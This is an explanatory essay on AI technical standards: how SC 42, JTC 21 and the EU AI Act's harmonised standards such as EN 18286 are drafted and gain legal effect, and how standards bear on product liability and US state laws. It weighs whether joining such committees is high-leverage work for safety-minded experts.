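# Is AI standards work a high-leverage path for safety-minded experts?

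## AI standards, the bodies that write them and the case for joining

A technical standard is a published document, agreed in a recognised body, that sets requirements, methods or definitions for repeated use. Standards for artificial intelligence (AI) cover matters such as how developers should assess a system's risks, what they should log while it runs and how they should keep a human in charge of it. Committees of volunteers and company employees write most of these standards. In the European Union, they also supply technical detail for the AI Act, so a committee's wording can guide companies across the whole market.

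Some people who worry about very large-scale harm from AI argue that an expert who joins the right committee can shape what developers do in many countries at once, by attending some meetings and doing a lot of redrafting. Peter Cihon's *Standards for AI Governance* (2019) made this argument early and at length. People still disagree about whether it is right, and whether such an expert would do more good on a standards committee than in research, in government or inside a company.

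Supporters and sceptics of standards work disagree only partly about facts. Supporters stress that the committees take in outside experts, reward technical argument and produce texts that are used across borders. Sceptics are more concerned with what the texts contain, which they say is mostly practices that leading firms have already worked out. Writing these down helps firms that lag behind but may do little about the most capable models, where the gravest risks lie. Sceptics also doubt that the texts come soon enough or require much beyond paperwork. Some of the disagreement is verbal, because people in AI policy use the word "standard" for several different things.

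### What counts as a standard

CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and electrotechnical standardisation, publish most European standards. Under the definition on their introductory page, *European Standards*, a standard must be based on consensus and approved by a recognised body. Their everyday example is EN 71, a series on toy safety that protects children even if their parents have never heard of it. An AI example is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, which helps an organisation set up an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and reviews it uses to run its AI work. Unlike EN 71, which covers the product itself, ISO/IEC 42001 covers the organisation, so a company can follow it without making any particular model safer.

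Unlike a law, a standard is voluntary until a law, a contract or a customer gives someone a reason to follow it. The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, which are those used for purposes the Act lists, such as hiring or critical infrastructure. Harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request, translate those requirements into technical specifications. A developer who follows a harmonised standard that the EU has formally cited is presumed to conform with the law.

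Guidelines are also voluntary, but a ministry or agency can issue one without a vote by a committee of national bodies. The EU has something between a guideline and a standard for general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models usable for many tasks. Their makers can follow a code of practice, which the European Commission describes as a practical tool similar to a harmonised standard but without the presumption of conformity.

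Company policies bind only the company that adopts them, and the company can rewrite them. They can still be called standards, as Microsoft's internal Responsible AI Standard is. At a February 2026 panel summarised in Digital Watch's *Setting the Rules* (2026), speakers used "standards" for benchmarking methods, for safety guidelines that follow a product's release and for broad norms of governance. Writers on AI safety also use the term in another sense. *Safety standards*, an essay on AI regulation, defines a safety standard as a policy that a laboratory agrees to follow, or must follow by law, with obligations that apply once a system has specified properties, such as the ability to replicate autonomously. A rule of that kind could stop a company from proceeding. Committee standards need not contain such a rule, so an argument for safety standards in this sense is not by itself an argument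 for joining a standards committee.

### Who writes them

The main international body for AI standards is SC 42, a subcommittee that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run jointly. Its parent committee, which covers information technology, dates from 1987 and had published about 3,000 standards by 2019. The engineers' association IEEE also writes AI standards, and individuals can join its working groups more easily. Cihon still rated SC 42 the better venue for long-term engagement, because governments write ISO standards into regulation and he found no similar mandates for IEEE standards.

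The European counterpart is JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. The Danish standards body provides its secretariat. According to CEN-CENELEC, JTC 21 adopts suitable international standards, including those from SC 42, and writes its own where European law or policy needs something else. For example, the European Commission found that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 did not match the quality management system that the AI Act requires, and asked for a new standard. The Commission's full request covers ten areas, including risk management, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity. Commission officials attend JTC 21's meetings as observers and advisers but do not draft standards.

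The members of these organisations are national standards bodies, such as BSI in Britain, DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. Each gathers domestic opinion in a "mirror committee" that follows the work of the international or European one. Individual delegates normally start by joining a mirror committee, where they can influence the national position and seek nomination to the groups that draft the text.

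The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a federal agency. Its best-known AI document, the AI Risk Management Framework, is voluntary guidance that NIST issued without a vote by national standards bodies. NIST also helps steer American participation in other standards bodies. In a 2019 order, the president told NIST to plan which ones the government should engage with.

### From work item to published standard

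Anyone may propose a European standard, though most proposals come from the national members. The Commission starts others by sending a provisional request, which the relevant technical bodies examine and comment on, according to CEN-CENELEC. A project becomes a work item when a committee accepts it, and the member countries must then halt national work on the same subject.

A working group of experts then writes the draft. Under CENELEC's *Drafting of European Standards up to Enquiry stage*, the committee's secretary circulates at least one working version for a comment period of four weeks to three months. The working group's convenor judges, with the group's agreement, whether its members have reached consensus, and passes the draft to the parent committee.

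The draft then goes to public enquiry. Anyone with an interest, including manufacturers, authorities and consumer groups, may comment on it, and the national members vote on it. Votes are weighted by population, according to ITS Standards' *How we work*. The experts who wrote the text have no vote. CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote* tells each member to reflect the balance of opinion among its country's interested parties, and to abstain if the country has no agreed position or no expertise.

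The committee works through the comments and then sends a final draft to the formal vote, unless the enquiry went well enough to skip that stage. CEN's *Formal Vote* gives members four weeks, allows no extension and requires a justification for every negative vote. Technical comments made at this stage wait for the next revision, because the technical content can't change between the vote and publication. CEN also expects a member that approved the draft at enquiry to approve it again, unless the text has changed substantially or a consultant who assesses draft harmonised standards has judged it inadequate. If the vote fails, the committee can try once more with a modified text, hand the work to ISO, publish it as a lesser kind of document or drop it. If the vote succeeds, the national bodies publish the text as their own standard, withdraw any conflicting standards and review the new one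 within five years.

An expert who wants to change the substance of a standard has the most opportunity in the working group and somewhat less during the enquiry. Someone who joins only for the formal vote can help to block the text but cannot improve it.

ISO, IEC and CEN share a definition of consensus, reproduced in Electropedia's *consensus* (2013). It requires general agreement, marked by the "absence of sustained opposition" on matters of substance from any major group with a stake in the text, and a process that tries to take every view into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. According to a note, consensus need not imply unanimity, which CEN defines separately as the absence of negative votes. A single delegate therefore has no veto, but an objection shared by a whole interest group, such as consumer organisations or medium-sized software firms, is much harder to override.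 This helps a safety-minded delegate who has found allies, but it equally helps a bloc of companies that wants a requirement removed. As Cihon observed, small changes to a text are often enough to bring the parties together, but they can also remove the substance of a requirement.

### The original case for taking part

Cihon wrote his report at the Center for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, with funding from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. He argued that governments competing to attract AI companies have a reason to regulate them lightly, and that one country's leniency puts pressure on others to do the same. International standards offered a way around this problem because trade agreements, public procurement and multinationals' demands on their suppliers could already spread them. He hoped that standards would spread safe practices and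 build trust between rival laboratories, since a laboratory that publicly commits to a known standard reveals something about how it works without exposing its research.

Cihon then argued that individual experts have more influence on a standards committee than elsewhere, because they help write the rule and keep their research posts. United Nations expert groups produce advice, while legislatures take limited testimony and decide for themselves. Regulatory agencies give experts real power, but only if they give up research to work there. He concluded that the international standards bodies were an efficient place for a researcher who wanted to "maximize her global regulatory impact".

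Cihon was fairly careful about what standards could achieve. He separated "network" standards, which firms adopt in their own interest (a Wi-Fi device is of little use if it cannot connect to others), from "enforced" standards, which cost the adopter money and mainly benefit other people. Enforced standards need an auditor, a regulator or a demanding customer behind them. A safety standard for basic AI research would be an enforced standard, and he thought one unlikely to develop without a concerted effort by the AI community. His main precedent was ISO 14001, on environmental management. By 2017 organisations in 171 countries held more than 360,000 certificates, and certification could cost more than $100,000 per facility, so firms had plainly accepted real expense. But Cihon pointed out that the standard had not solved the larger environmental problems.

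For AI, he suggested starting with a simple checklist that researchers would complete before a project, recording a precise specification of the system, the steps taken to make it robust and the methods for checking its behaviour. Monitoring of high-risk projects and certification by third parties might follow as capabilities grew. The timing looked favourable, as SC 42's group on trustworthiness was drafting only three technical reports. He thought the one on the robustness of neural networks was the most valuable place to help. Google and Microsoft were the only leading AI organisations on the American committee that mirrored SC 42, and no leading AI organisation sat on the British one.

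The case for joining is weakest in its evidence that individuals have influence. Cihon inferred this influence from how the committees work. His most concrete example of influence is Microsoft, which placed its experts on several national committees that then swayed ISO's discussions of the company's Open XML document format. That shows what a determined employer with many delegates can do, but he offered no example of a lone researcher swaying a committee with a good argument.

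AI developers have also begun to join the standards bodies. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists SC 42 and a NIST-led AI consortium among the bodies the company takes part in. OpenAI also helped found the Appia Foundation, which plans to turn international standards into practical assessment criteria. In 2019, a safety researcher could claim to bring knowledge of advanced AI that the committees lacked. That claim is weaker when developers attend, and a researcher's independence from them may now be the stronger reason to join.

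Cullen O'Keefe, Jade Leung, Markus Anderljung and their co-authors extended the argument to the most capable models in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They asked policymakers to set up lasting processes for safety and ethics experts, researchers, academics and consumer representatives to develop and refine safety standards. Good practices could grow into national and international standards, which could eventually form the basis of regulatory requirements. On this account, technical standards are useful before any law exists because they spread good practice, and they give legislators something to build on. O'Keefe and his co-authors conceded that standards for such models were still nascent, and that the field lacked a robust set of tests for dangerous capabilities. Without such tests, a committee can require a developer to look for a danger but cannot easily specify what an adequate search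 involves.

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), a survey of expert opinion, described a simple model of the route to law: companies experiment, best practices emerge, those practices inform standard-setting, and the standards pass into law. It added that the steps often run in parallel. This matters for a would-be delegate, who would arrive after companies had settled what good practice was if the steps ran strictly in order.

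Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, found considerable ambiguity about what to standardise for advanced AI, when, and through which body. They would leave detailed technical specifications to newer, more agile institutions and have the established standards bodies handle well-understood problems. If they are right, an expert on frontier models might do better to develop tests and methods elsewhere and let the standards committees adopt them later.

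### The four links in any claim of leverage

These arguments differ in emphasis, but each one needs the same chain of events to hold before a committee seat makes anyone safer.

1. The expert changes the text. The standard has to come out better than the one the committee would have produced without that person.
2. The text takes effect in time, while the systems it covers are still the ones that matter.
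3. The developers who matter follow it. For catastrophic risk from the most capable models, these are the few companies that train them. Wide adoption among makers of hiring software would not be enough.
4. Following it lowers risk, because it changes what a developer builds, releases or withholds and not merely what it writes down.

The probabilities of the links multiply. If each of four links has a 50% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the whole chain has a one in sixteen chance. Strengthening one link can also weaken another. A demanding clause would do more to lower risk, but it attracts more opposition in the working group, takes longer to agree and gives developers more reason to look for another route. Working groups approve a mild clause quickly, and companies may adopt it widely because it requires little beyond what they already do.

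## How a European AI standard gains legal effect

The European Union gives developers their clearest legal reason to follow a standards committee's text. Since 1985, under a policy called the New Approach, EU product laws have set out "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to European standards. The AI Act follows this pattern. It requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that develops it, to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to reduce risks until the remaining risk is acceptable. The Act gives no figure for either, so providers look to the standards to find out what is sufficient.

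A committee's text carries the presumption of conformity only after the Commission assesses it and cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

### From request to citation

Article 40 of the Act requires the Commission to request standards for all the requirements on high-risk systems. The Commission made its first request to CEN and CENELEC in 2023, before the Act had passed, and replaced it with an amended one in 2025. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 40*, every request must specify that the standards be clear and consistent with those for products that other EU laws already regulate.

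The article also requires participants to promote investment, innovation and the competitiveness of the EU market, as well as a balanced representation of interests. If a delegate proposes an expensive safety test, colleagues may therefore be able to quote the Act in favour of a cheaper one.

In July 2026 the EU's legislators added a paragraph to Article 40(2) of the AI Act through an amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Commission must now also request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and older product laws together, such as the one on toys. This creates more drafting work, some of which will probably involve committees that specialise in the products and know less about AI.

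The European Commission watches the drafting closely. In February 2026 it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it had seven officials registered as observers in JTC 21. Five came from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act's implementation. The observers explain the law to the drafters and try to catch problems that would later prevent citation. In February 2025 about a dozen officials also reviewed every draft then in progress. They found problems with the level of technical detail, how the standards fitted together and the scope of individual texts.

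Commission staff carry out the final assessment, although the Commission can hire outside consultants. The staff use a checklist that the Commission agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under the checklist, requirements should leave no room for arbitrary choices, tests should be reproducible, and the text should not interpret the law. Requirements should also cover the design and properties of the product, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it.

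The Commission's power to refuse citation is fairly narrow. The EU's general regulation on standardisation obliges it to cite a standard that satisfies the legal requirements the standard aims to cover. If a standard falls short, the Commission can refuse to cite it, or cite it with a restriction that withholds the presumption from particular clauses. It cannot refuse merely because it would have chosen a different test. The Commission told the Ombudsman that once the legal objectives are fulfilled, it is "not empowered to interfere in the drafting of the standards on substance".

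A member state or the European Parliament can also challenge a citation by lodging a formal objection if it thinks the cited standard does not entirely satisfy the law. The Commission must then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

### The first case: EN 18286

EN 18286:2026 is the first standard to complete this process for the AI Act. It sets requirements for a provider's quality management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures that keep its AI systems in line with the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as part of a suite of standards, applicable in any sector. The convenor of its working group comes from Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms. The consumer organisation ANEC contributed from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*.

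The catalogue entry in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records that the national bodies' formal vote on EN 18286 closed on 11 June 2026. Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of regulatory changes, dates the standard's adoption to 12 July and its legal effect to 14 October, following the publication of Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 in the Official Journal. In the three months between those dates, a provider could follow the standard but gained no presumption of conformity by doing so.

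An annex to the harmonised standard, usually labelled Annex ZA, shows how far the presumption of conformity reaches. Its table matches the standard's clauses to the articles of the law. If the table omits a duty or marks it as not covered, the provider has to demonstrate compliance with that duty another way.

This is easy to overlook with EN 18286 because Article 17, the provision behind it, touches on nearly everything a provider does. It requires procedures for design control, testing, data management, risk management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents, among other things. CEN-CENELEC accordingly describes the standard as addressing risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity.

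But a company can have a procedure for managing data and still have bad data. Article 10 of the Act covers the data themselves, Article 9 covers the risk management system, and Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Commission has asked for standards on these subjects too. A company that sells hiring software could follow EN 18286 fully and still break the law because its training data badly under-represent some group of applicants.

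The Act's wording also leaves some doubt about whether the presumption covers quality management. Article 40(1) attaches the presumption to the requirements in Section 2 of the chapter on high-risk systems. That section ends at Article 15, while Article 17, which covers quality management, is in Section 3. The European Commission's 2025 request likewise ties the presumption to Articles 9 to 15. Read literally, these texts give a provider no presumption for its quality management system.

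The Commission evidently reads the Act more generously. It considered whether ISO/IEC 42001 could give a presumption of conformity for Article 17, rejected it for other reasons, and later cited EN 18286. The paragraph that legislators added in 2026 also mentions a presumption for both sections, but only in telling the Commission what to request. A provider can probably rely on the Commission's reading, but an opponent in court would have an argument against it.

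### What the presumption is worth

Use of the standard remains voluntary. A provider may ignore EN 18286 and design its own quality management system, but must then be able to show the authorities that this system satisfies Article 17. A provider that has followed the standard can cite that, and an authority that disagrees has to explain why. This is valuable to a small company that would otherwise pay lawyers to work out what the Act requires, but less so to a large developer with its own compliance department.

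The presumption is also rebuttable, so an authority can still bring evidence that a system fails a requirement. The Commission overstated the presumption when it told the Ombudsman that manufacturers who rely on cited standards are "automatically deemed compliant". Article 79 of the Act lists shortcomings in a harmonised standard among the causes of non-compliance that an authority may report. Under Article 82, an authority can demand corrective measures for a system that complies with the Act but still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

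The presumption has little practical effect for now. Legislators have postponed the duties on high-risk systems, and the Act will not take full effect until 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Article 40 would allow the same presumption for general-purpose AI models, but the Commission's current request covers only high-risk systems.

### When a standard replaces an outside assessor

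Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43, the provider either does this itself or pays a notified body, an independent assessor that a national authority has approved. Which option is allowed depends on the system and, in some cases, on standards.

The clearest case is biometrics, which includes systems that identify people by their faces or infer their emotions. A provider that has applied harmonised standards for all the Section 2 requirements may assess its own system. If the standards do not exist, or the provider has applied only some of them, a notified body must assess the system. If the Commission has cited a standard with a restriction, a notified body must assess the restricted part.

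For the other uses that the Act lists as high-risk, providers assess their own systems, whether or not they follow a standard. The committee's text gives them criteria for that assessment.

Some product laws, such as the one on toys, let a manufacturer skip outside assessment if it has applied harmonised standards for all the relevant requirements. For AI in regulated products, the amended Article 43(3) of the AI Act allows this only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards, or an official substitute, for every requirement in Section 2 of the Act. Under the same paragraph, a manufacturer need not choose outside assessment just because a product has a high-risk AI system as a safety component, if the product law does not require it.

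EN 18286 alone does not qualify a provider for either of these exits, because quality management is outside Section 2. Providers will also need the rest of the suite. Once they have it, a weak standard could both set a low bar and let the provider skip the independent assessor who might have noticed. Committee members who care about outside scrutiny therefore have a strong reason to make the tests precise, since in these cases the provider may be the only one who ever runs them.

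### Common specifications

Under Article 41, the Commission can bypass the standards committees and write "common specifications", which give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. It may do so if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, or deliver a standard that departs from the request or does too little to address fundamental rights. Even then, it may act only if no suitable standard has been cited or is likely to be cited within a reasonable time.

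Common specifications are somewhat harder to ignore than standards, because a provider that departs from them has to justify its own solution as at least equivalent. They are also temporary, because the Commission must repeal them, or the overlapping parts, once it cites a harmonised standard on the same requirements.

In theory this should deter committees from stalling or weakening a text, since they could lose the job to officials, but so far the threat has been faint. The Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it was worried about delays but had no plans for common specifications, and might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It would reconsider if finished standards proved inadequate. A delegate who helps to block a weak draft in the hope that the Commission will write a stronger one is therefore taking a considerable risk. The more likely result, at least for a while, is guidance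 that gives no presumption of conformity.

### Two court rulings

The Court of Justice of the European Union has twice ruled on the legal status of harmonised standards. In the first case, *James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14, decided in 2016), a builder had used crushed stone from the supplier Irish Asphalt under a youth centre in Dublin, and the floors and ceilings cracked because the stone contained pyrite. The builder argued that the stone did not meet a standard named in the contract, the Irish version of a European harmonised standard. Ireland's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice how to interpret the European standard.

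The Court of Justice accepted the question and held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published its reference, even though a private body wrote it and nobody has to use it. The Court reasoned that such a standard implements an EU law, and that the Commission initiates, manages and monitors work on it. It also held that the standard did not bind the Irish court in deciding whether the supplier had kept its contract, and that the presumption did not settle whether the stone was of merchantable quality under Irish sales law.

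The ruling confirms that the text drafters write can have legal effects, but it also gives judges the final say on what that text means. If a working group leaves a phrase vague to reach agreement, judges may give it a meaning that none of the members intended. The ruling also made the Commission more careful. It has since revised its template for requests, written guidance for officials on checking standards before citation, and increased its presence in drafting meetings. It now publishes citations in the part of the Official Journal reserved for legislation.

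The second case, *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P, decided in 2024), was about public access to standards. Two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, three on toy safety and one on the release of nickel. The Commission refused, citing the standards bodies' commercial interests, and the EU's lower court agreed. The Court of Justice overturned the refusal. It found an overriding public interest in disclosing the standards, because they form part of EU law and people must be able to read the law that applies to them.

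The judgment makes it easier for outsiders to criticise a finished AI standard, but it may do little to help them while the standard is being drafted. The Commission argues that a draft has no legal effect and so is not part of EU law until it is cited. On this view, the judgment does not cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions, and the Commission must withhold them to protect the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. Outsiders can still comment at the public enquiry, but few will know which arguments the working group has already heard and rejected.

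### Do the drafters write the law?

In a July 2025 complaint to the Ombudsman, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, argued that harmonised standards are part of EU law and should therefore meet the usual requirements for openness and accountability. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations and ensure that consultants disclose their clients. It also claimed that a few large companies dominate the work on AI standards.

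The complaint is fairly strong. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and for most providers JTC 21 will decide what counts as appropriate. The Commission also admits that it cannot dictate technical content, which supports the complaint. It has no record of who employs the experts, and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each of them.

On the question of dominance, the Commission cited a 2025 JTC 21 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. This is some evidence against the complaint, but a headcount does not show who writes the clauses, and "independents" could include consultants with corporate clients.

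The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, found no maladministration. The Ombudsman concluded that standards undergo "meaningful substantive review" before the Commission approves them, though she encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency. Her finding covers the Commission's procedures, not the quality of any standard. EN 18286 has only just been cited, so there is little record of how strict the Commission will be with finished AI standards. The Commission reports that in other fields, drafts were commonly rejected or revised further when it relied on outside consultants. ISO/IEC 42001 did not pass either, so the review is evidently more than a formality.

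Even without a review, the drafters cannot add a use to the high-risk list, create a fine or extend a duty to companies that the Act leaves out. Legislators can also change the law that the standards support. The 2026 amendments allow the Commission to limit some of the Act's requirements for products where another law protects people equally well. They also treat certain systems as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if they satisfy the EU's separate law on the cybersecurity of digital products. Each such change reduces some companies' need for the AI standard on the same subject.

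The committees may have influenced the law most by being late, though safety-minded experts would hardly join one for that purpose. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) list the delayed preparation of standards among the reasons that compliance had become more burdensome than expected and that the Act therefore needed amending.

Drafters write the most convenient way of complying with the law, so the claim that they write the law itself is about half right. The Commission assesses each standard and should not cite one that falls short of the Act, which sets a minimum for what drafters can agree. Using the standard is voluntary, which roughly limits how strict it can be, because a provider that finds it too demanding can try to prove compliance another way. Within those limits, an expert can make a real difference, for example by specifying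 how a provider must test a system's robustness and what result counts as a failure, but they could not use a harmonised standard to forbid the sale of a system that the Act allows.

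## Standards as the yardstick of care in court and statute

A harmonised standard mainly helps a developer in its dealings with regulators. Standards can also matter after an accident, when an injured person sues and a court has to decide whether the product was safe enough or the developer careful enough. Few judges know how a competent developer would have tested a vision system, so they rely on expert witnesses, who look for published support for their opinions. A standard can therefore decide a case even if no law required the developer to follow it, and it can help either side.

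### Three meanings of "state of the art"

Laws and judges often measure a product against the "state of the art", but the phrase has at least three meanings. The strictest is the best protection that anyone could have built at the time, even if no company did. A more moderate meaning is the methods that most specialists accept as sound. The most lenient is what is customary in the industry.

Suppose a research group shows that a new test exposes a dangerous fault in vision systems. Developers could use the test immediately. The test becomes generally acknowledged once other specialists have repeated the result and agreed on how to run it. It becomes customary when most companies run it, which may take several more years or never happen.

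A committee standard is usually good evidence of what is generally acknowledged, because the committee had to reach general agreement. It is weaker evidence of what is technically possible, since drafting takes years and companies that would have to pay for a new method can object to it. If the members write down what their employers already do, the standard is evidence only of custom.

The AI Act uses the moderate meaning. Under Article 8(1), high-risk systems must meet the Act's requirements in light of their intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". A provider need not adopt every technique in a recent paper, but it cannot excuse a poor system by showing that its competitors' systems are just as poor. The article does not specify how to establish what is generally acknowledged, and a published standard is the obvious source. The standard's drafters may therefore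 influence even providers that design their own solution instead of following it, because an authority can use the standard to judge whether that solution is good enough.

### Why following the industry is not enough

The outcome of a German case about airbags depended on which of these meanings applied. The Bundesgerichtshof, the country's highest civil court, ruled on it in *Zur Haftung eines Fahrzeugherstellers für die Fehlauslösung von Airbags* (2009). In April 2003, two side airbags in a BMW went off when they should not have. The driver claimed that the car had only hit a pothole or swerved onto the verge, and that the airbags injured his carotid artery and led to a stroke.

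An appeal court in Jena rejected the claim. It held that the available ways to prevent such misfires were elaborate, expensive and not state of the art. But an expert had reported that manufacturers could fit ultrasonic sensors around a car to check for contact with an object before the airbags fired.

The Bundesgerichtshof overturned the decision. It suspected that the Jena court had confused the state of the art with industry custom, which can lag behind technical development. A manufacturer must take the precautions that the latest science and technology make possible, as long as they are reasonable in the circumstances.

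This strict test has limits. A safer design counts only once it is ready for series production, so a manufacturer need not use designs that have only been proposed or are still in trials. Whether a precaution is reasonable depends on its cost and the size of the danger, and courts expect more when lives are at stake. If no available design can remove a risk, the manufacturer must weigh the risk against the product's benefits and decide whether to sell it at all. The court sent the case back for further findings and did not itself hold the manufacturer liable.

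The judgment concerns custom and does not rule on published standards, but its reasoning extends to them fairly easily. (ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, was not published until 2011.) If a manufacturer can't escape liability by doing what its competitors do, it can hardly escape by following a document in which they recorded those practices. On this reasoning, a standard sets at most a minimum level of care.

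American law reached a similar position in 1932, in *The T.J. Hooper*. Two tugs had lost their coal barges in a storm off the New Jersey coast. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so the crews missed the weather warnings that would have sent them to shelter. Most tug owners did not supply receivers at the time. Judge Learned Hand, writing for a federal appeals court, held the owners liable anyway. He reasoned that receivers were cheap and reliable, and that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a useful device. The court technically found the tugs unseaworthy, but lawyers cite the case for the general rule that an industry's custom can be negligent.

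Industry custom is still evidence, however, and so are published standards. An American jury may hear that a developer followed a recognised standard and may well find this persuasive. The claimant then has to explain why the whole industry, or the committee that wrote the standard, accepted too little care.

### The EU's new product liability law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 law on defective products. Under a correction the EU published in May, it applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The old law still governs earlier products. Member states have until 9 December to put the new rules into national law.

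Claimants must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Software counts as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. According to DataGuidance's *EU* (2024), the directive's recitals treat the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property unless the owner uses it only for work, and destruction or corruption of data unless the owner uses it even partly for work. It does not cover every harm that AI standards address. A job applicant unfairly rejected by hiring software, for example, would have to rely on other laws, such as anti-discrimination law.

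Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, the product's ability to keep learning after sale and any relevant safety requirements. The directive does not list voluntary standards among these circumstances, but the list is not exhaustive, so either side can cite one. A product is not defective merely because someone sells a safer one, but a standard can help to show that people were entitled to expect the safer level.

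The directive also makes some claims easier to prove. A court must presume that a product was defective if:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence that it was obliged to disclose
- the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement that exists to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered
- an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage.

If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, claimants need only show that a defect or causal link is likely, and the court must then presume it. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions.

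Ignoring a voluntary standard does not trigger any of them, because the standard is not a mandatory requirement. Breaching the AI Act could trigger one, and a claimant might then use the standard to show what the Act's vague words require, such as what counts as an "appropriate" level of robustness. This argument will be of little use until the Act's postponed duties on high-risk systems apply.

Standards may also help claimants by ensuring that records exist. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order disclosure, but the developer cannot disclose a test it never ran or a log it never kept. If a standard requires developers to record their tests and known faults, the claimant's expert has records to examine. Even a standard that mostly requires paperwork can therefore be useful in court, provided the developer follows it honestly.

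The manufacturer's most important defence is development risk. It escapes liability if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Its own ignorance is not enough. The Bundesgerichtshof applied the same principle under the older law and added that the test concerns the general danger of a design, not the exact fault. The car's manufacturer had recalled the previous model in 1999 because of airbag misfires, so it knew of the danger, and its mistaken belief that a redesign had solved the problem was no defence. The defence would probably also fail for a developer that knows its chatbot sometimes encourages self-harm and wrongly believes that retraining has fixed this.

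For software, the relevant knowledge can include what people learn after the sale. The directive also covers the period in which the product remains within the manufacturer's control, and a company that can still send updates has that control. A standard that describes a new hazard in 2030 might therefore count against a developer that released its system in 2028 and never updated it.

This gives delegates a modest opportunity. An annex that names a hazard without setting a requirement still makes it hard for a developer to argue that nobody could have known about it. But a research paper may do the same and can appear much sooner. The annex mostly saves the claimant from having to find the paper and prove that specialists took it seriously. The defence may also be unavailable in some countries, because member states can keep existing laws that exclude it and add new exclusions for specific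 product categories.

### State laws that reward a named framework

Some American states have written frameworks into their statutes. The Colorado General Assembly (2024) passed an AI act that gave companies a defence if they discovered their own violations through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and corrected them. They also had to otherwise comply with both NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or with an equivalent framework. Companies had to prove that they met these conditions, and they could use the defence only against the state's attorney general, not in private lawsuits.

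This was a striking result for work on ISO/IEC 42001, which became part of a state's law within a year of publication, but it did not last. Legislators delayed the act and then replaced it with the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which the governor signed in May 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law requires companies to tell people about certain automated decisions and to offer human review after an unfavourable one, but it contains no defence for following a framework. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move towards clear rules and away from "papering defenses through assessments and risk frameworks".

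The old defence will probably disappear before anyone uses it. Enforcement was suspended after the AI company xAI challenged the original act, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). That lawsuit could also delay the new law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The attorney general's October draft rules kept the January date. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations.

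Texas has a narrower defence. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, protects a company that discovers a violation through internal review while substantially complying with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. The company can avoid a penalty of up to $200,000 for a violation it cannot correct. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* calls this defence "self-discovery".

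Following the framework gives a company limited extra protection. A company that discovers the violation through its own testing or someone else's report has a defence without following any framework. Most of the prohibitions also require intent, such as intent to discriminate unlawfully or to incite self-harm, so a merely careless developer would seldom need the defence. As in Colorado, private individuals can't sue under the statute.

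Texas's law refers to the "most recent version" of NIST's profile, and Colorado's old act used similar wording for NIST's main framework. Whoever revises such a document can therefore change the conditions of a legal defence without a vote in the legislature. But standards delegates have no vote on NIST's texts, and a committee's standard would count in Texas only if it qualified as another recognised framework. Neither state designed its law for the most capable models, which some states cover in separate statutes.

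### One claim under two standards

Suppose that in 2029, when the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems apply, a European town controls its traffic lights with AI software that the developer never tested in heavy rain. One rainy evening, the software fails to detect a cyclist still crossing a junction and gives the cars a green light. One of them hits her, and she sues the developer under the new product liability rules.

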